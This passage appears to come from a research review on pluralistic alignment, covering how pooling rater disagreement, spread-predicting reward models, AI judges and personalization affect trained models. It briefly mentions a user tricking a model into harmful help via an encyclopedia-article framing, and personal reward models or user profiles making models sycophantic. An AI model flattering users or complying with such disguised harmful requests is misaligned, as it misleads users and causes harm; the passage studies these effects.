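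The 79% mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and does not by itself show that the responses expressed distinct cultural views. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of such views, but the researchers present only a few as illustrations.

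They also found that picking one winner per prompt made the responses in position A look dominant, with 57 wins to 36 for B and 14 for C, even though B received slightly more approvals in total. The tie-breaking rule may explain much of A's lead, because 44 prompts had no unique winner.

In 70% of cases in the study, a participant accepted at least two of the three responses. Whether that loss matters depends on what the developer does next. The researchers trained no model, and a reward model can give two good responses nearly equal scores. A single answer can also sometimes satisfy both groups. For example, a model asked when Malaysia became independent can explain that Malaya became independent in 1957 and that Malaysia was formed in 1963.

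### How pooling changed trained models

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on human ratings, varying whose ratings they used and how they combined them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They generated the responses with a small model that had no safety training, so that many would be objectionable. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 responses.

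Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories and are probably changes in odds, not in points on the scale.

The team then fine-tuned seven small models with direct preference optimization and had GPT-4o-mini score their responses. The table gives the results in percentage points of the judge's score.

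| What the team varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | 4.9 more emotionally aware |
| White instead of Black raters | 4.6 more emotionally aware |
| Female instead of male raters | 3.5 less toxic |
| Rating scale | Toxicity fell by 24.2 with five points, 22.5 with three, 19.8 with two |
| Treatment of disagreement | Toxicity fell by 24.2 with every rating kept, 22.9 with averages, 15.8 with majority votes, 14.6 with one rater picked per response, 3.9 with unanimous ratings only |

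The results for rater groups show that the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour, but not that one group's ratings are better. GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness by its own standard, which matched expert judgements 85% of the time. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might have scored higher if Black participants had been the judges. Raters within each group also disagreed considerably about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

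Keeping every rating produced an effect about 53% larger than using majority votes, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal. But unless the team evened out the amount of data, part of the advantage may come from having more to train on. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, whereas pooling leaves at most one label for each of the 1,761 responses. The unanimous set would have been smaller still, at perhaps 260 responses, because raters gave differing scores in about 85% of cases. The two-point scale has the same problem, because the team created it by dropping neutral ratings, which also reduced the data.

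Averaging and picking one rater are easier to compare, since both leave one label per response. Averaging did much better than picking one rater, and almost as well as keeping every rating. An average hides who disagreed, but it reduces random error and preserves more detail than a majority vote. The experiment is therefore good evidence against discarding ratings, but weaker evidence that giving a model the disagreement itself helps.

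### Reward models that predict a spread

A reward model can predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ means that raters' opinions of the response vary widely.

The team tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels to distinguish the two. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data alone and 77% for harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the mixture. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that a dataset combines conflicting standards.

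The spread of scores can also change which response wins. When a user tries to trick a model into giving harmful help, for instance by requesting an encyclopedia article on tools for cutting down a stop sign, some raters may find a compliant answer helpful and others may find it harmful. Suppose the compliant answer's scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while a refusal's have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The compliant answer has the higher mean, but at the 1st percentile, 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, it scores −1.33 and the refusal scores 0.13.

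An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of such prompts. A version of the new model that predicts a probability for each of several possible scores did so on only 13.4% when it ranked answers by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since the same model preferred the harmful answer on 32.1% of prompts when it ranked answers by their mean score. Cautious ranking also penalises harmless responses that divide people, such as a risky joke, and could make a chatbot bland.

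Zhang and colleagues found that the mean-and-variance model predicted individual raters' choices on MultiPref with only 53.3% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for an ordinary reward model. They raised its accuracy to 66.4% by training it on every verdict, including ties and strength of preference. A predicted difference of less than 0.5 counted as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Given one pair of responses that strongly divided raters and one that did not, the improved model identified the divisive pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for choosing pairs to recheck but too unreliable for deciding automatically which ones to remove. This training also needs several verdicts per pair, which cost more to collect.

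Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, avoided that cost by having a language model simulate ten raters for each pair. They used the votes to set a margin by which the winner's score should exceed the loser's:

margin = |votes for A − 5| / 5

The margin is the difference between the two responses' shares of the vote, so it is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for an eight-to-two split and 0 for an even split. For 150 pairs, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. On the 106 prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. It barely changed on the other prompts. The gain is small, and both the training votes and the test are based on guesses about what other people would choose.

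### AI judges that report a split

Developers who use an AI judge can train it to estimate what share of people would prefer each response. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, did this by rewarding the judge according to

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the judge's estimate that a rater will choose B, and y is 1 if the rater does and 0 otherwise. The best strategy is to report the true share. If 70% of people prefer B, an estimate of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.70 and claiming an even split earns 0.75.

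The judge can learn this from one vote per pair. With the same total number of votes, a judge trained this way on 50,000 prompts was more accurate than one that learned to copy the average of ten votes on 5,000 prompts, though the training methods also differed. For the Gemma-2-9B model, the typical error in the estimated share fell from about 35 percentage points to 28. Rescaling the untrained judge's confidence reduced it to 29, so most of that gain did not require retraining. Retraining did more to reduce the effect of response order. When the team swapped the two responses, the judge gave consistent verdicts in 89% of cases, up from 73%.

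However, the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing a range of characters. In the team's one comparison with people, the trained judge matched the majority verdict of three human raters 73% of the time. It is therefore still unknown how well the method predicts the spread of human opinion.

### Separate scores for raters and groups

A predicted spread of ratings shows that people disagree, but not which raters prefer what. To capture that, a developer can give each rater a separate set of weights for qualities such as length or formality. Since most people supply few ratings, developers usually start with the average rater's weights and adjust them gradually as the person rates more responses. Suppose the average rater picks prose over lists 40% of the time, and the model counts that average as 20 observations. A rater who picks prose in 4 of 5 comparisons gets an estimate of (8 + 4)/25,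 or 48%. After 40 of 50, the estimate is (8 + 40)/70, or 69%.

The measured benefit of personalization has been modest. Learning each rater's taste for prose barely improved Movva and colleagues' predictions. Personalization also requires the developer to store a profile of every user, and new users get the average model until they have rated enough responses.

Group weights need less data from each person. Counting votes from an under-represented group more heavily corrects the sample but still lets the larger group outvote the smaller one. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, aims to protect the group that a model serves worst by estimating a reward for each group and training the model to raise the lowest one.

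This protection can leave everyone else worse off. Suppose response X is worth 5 points to 99% of users and 1 point to the other 1%, while response Y is worth 3 and 2.5 points to them respectively. X has a much higher average, but Y is better for the worst-off group. Choosing Y gives the 1% an extra 1.5 points, but everyone else loses 2. That may be right if X would give the smaller group dangerous medical advice, but unreasonable if they only dislike its bullet points. The developer also has to decide which groups count, and a reward model's scores do not show whether a point means as much to one group as to another.

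Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers tested MaxMin-RLHF and several methods for personal reward models on simulated disagreements. The researchers chose how the groups in such data differ. Real raters may not divide into such clear groups, since country, age and politics predict little about an individual's choices.

### What a personal model should learn

Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that adapting models to individuals or communities may be more promising than using one model for everybody. The main objection is that a personal model could reinforce users' existing views. Someone who was in the wrong in a quarrel may give a chatbot a high rating for taking their side. Other people's votes can offset this in pooled data, but a personal reward model learns only from that user's votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that even including a profile of the user in the prompt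 can make models more sycophantic.

Supporters can reply that a developer need only personalise low-risk features such as formatting. The model's score for a response would then be

score for this user = shared score + user's weight × amount of formatting

Facts, political balance and criticism would stay in the shared score, so a user who rewarded flattery could not use this term to teach the model to flatter. Formatting is also worth personalising because raters differ so much over lists and prose.

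The reply works best for features that don't change the content. Length is a harder case, because a model that has learned to be brief may leave out a warning. Even if the user who asked about her mother's letter usually prefers short answers, the model should still tell her that the letter does not say to stop the tablets.

Restricting personalisation to style also ignores some differences that people care about. One grieving user may want a response that draws on their faith, while another would find that intrusive. The model could offer such a response when the user asks, without inferring anyone's religion from past ratings. Users would keep control, but those who never think to ask would get the same answer as everyone else.
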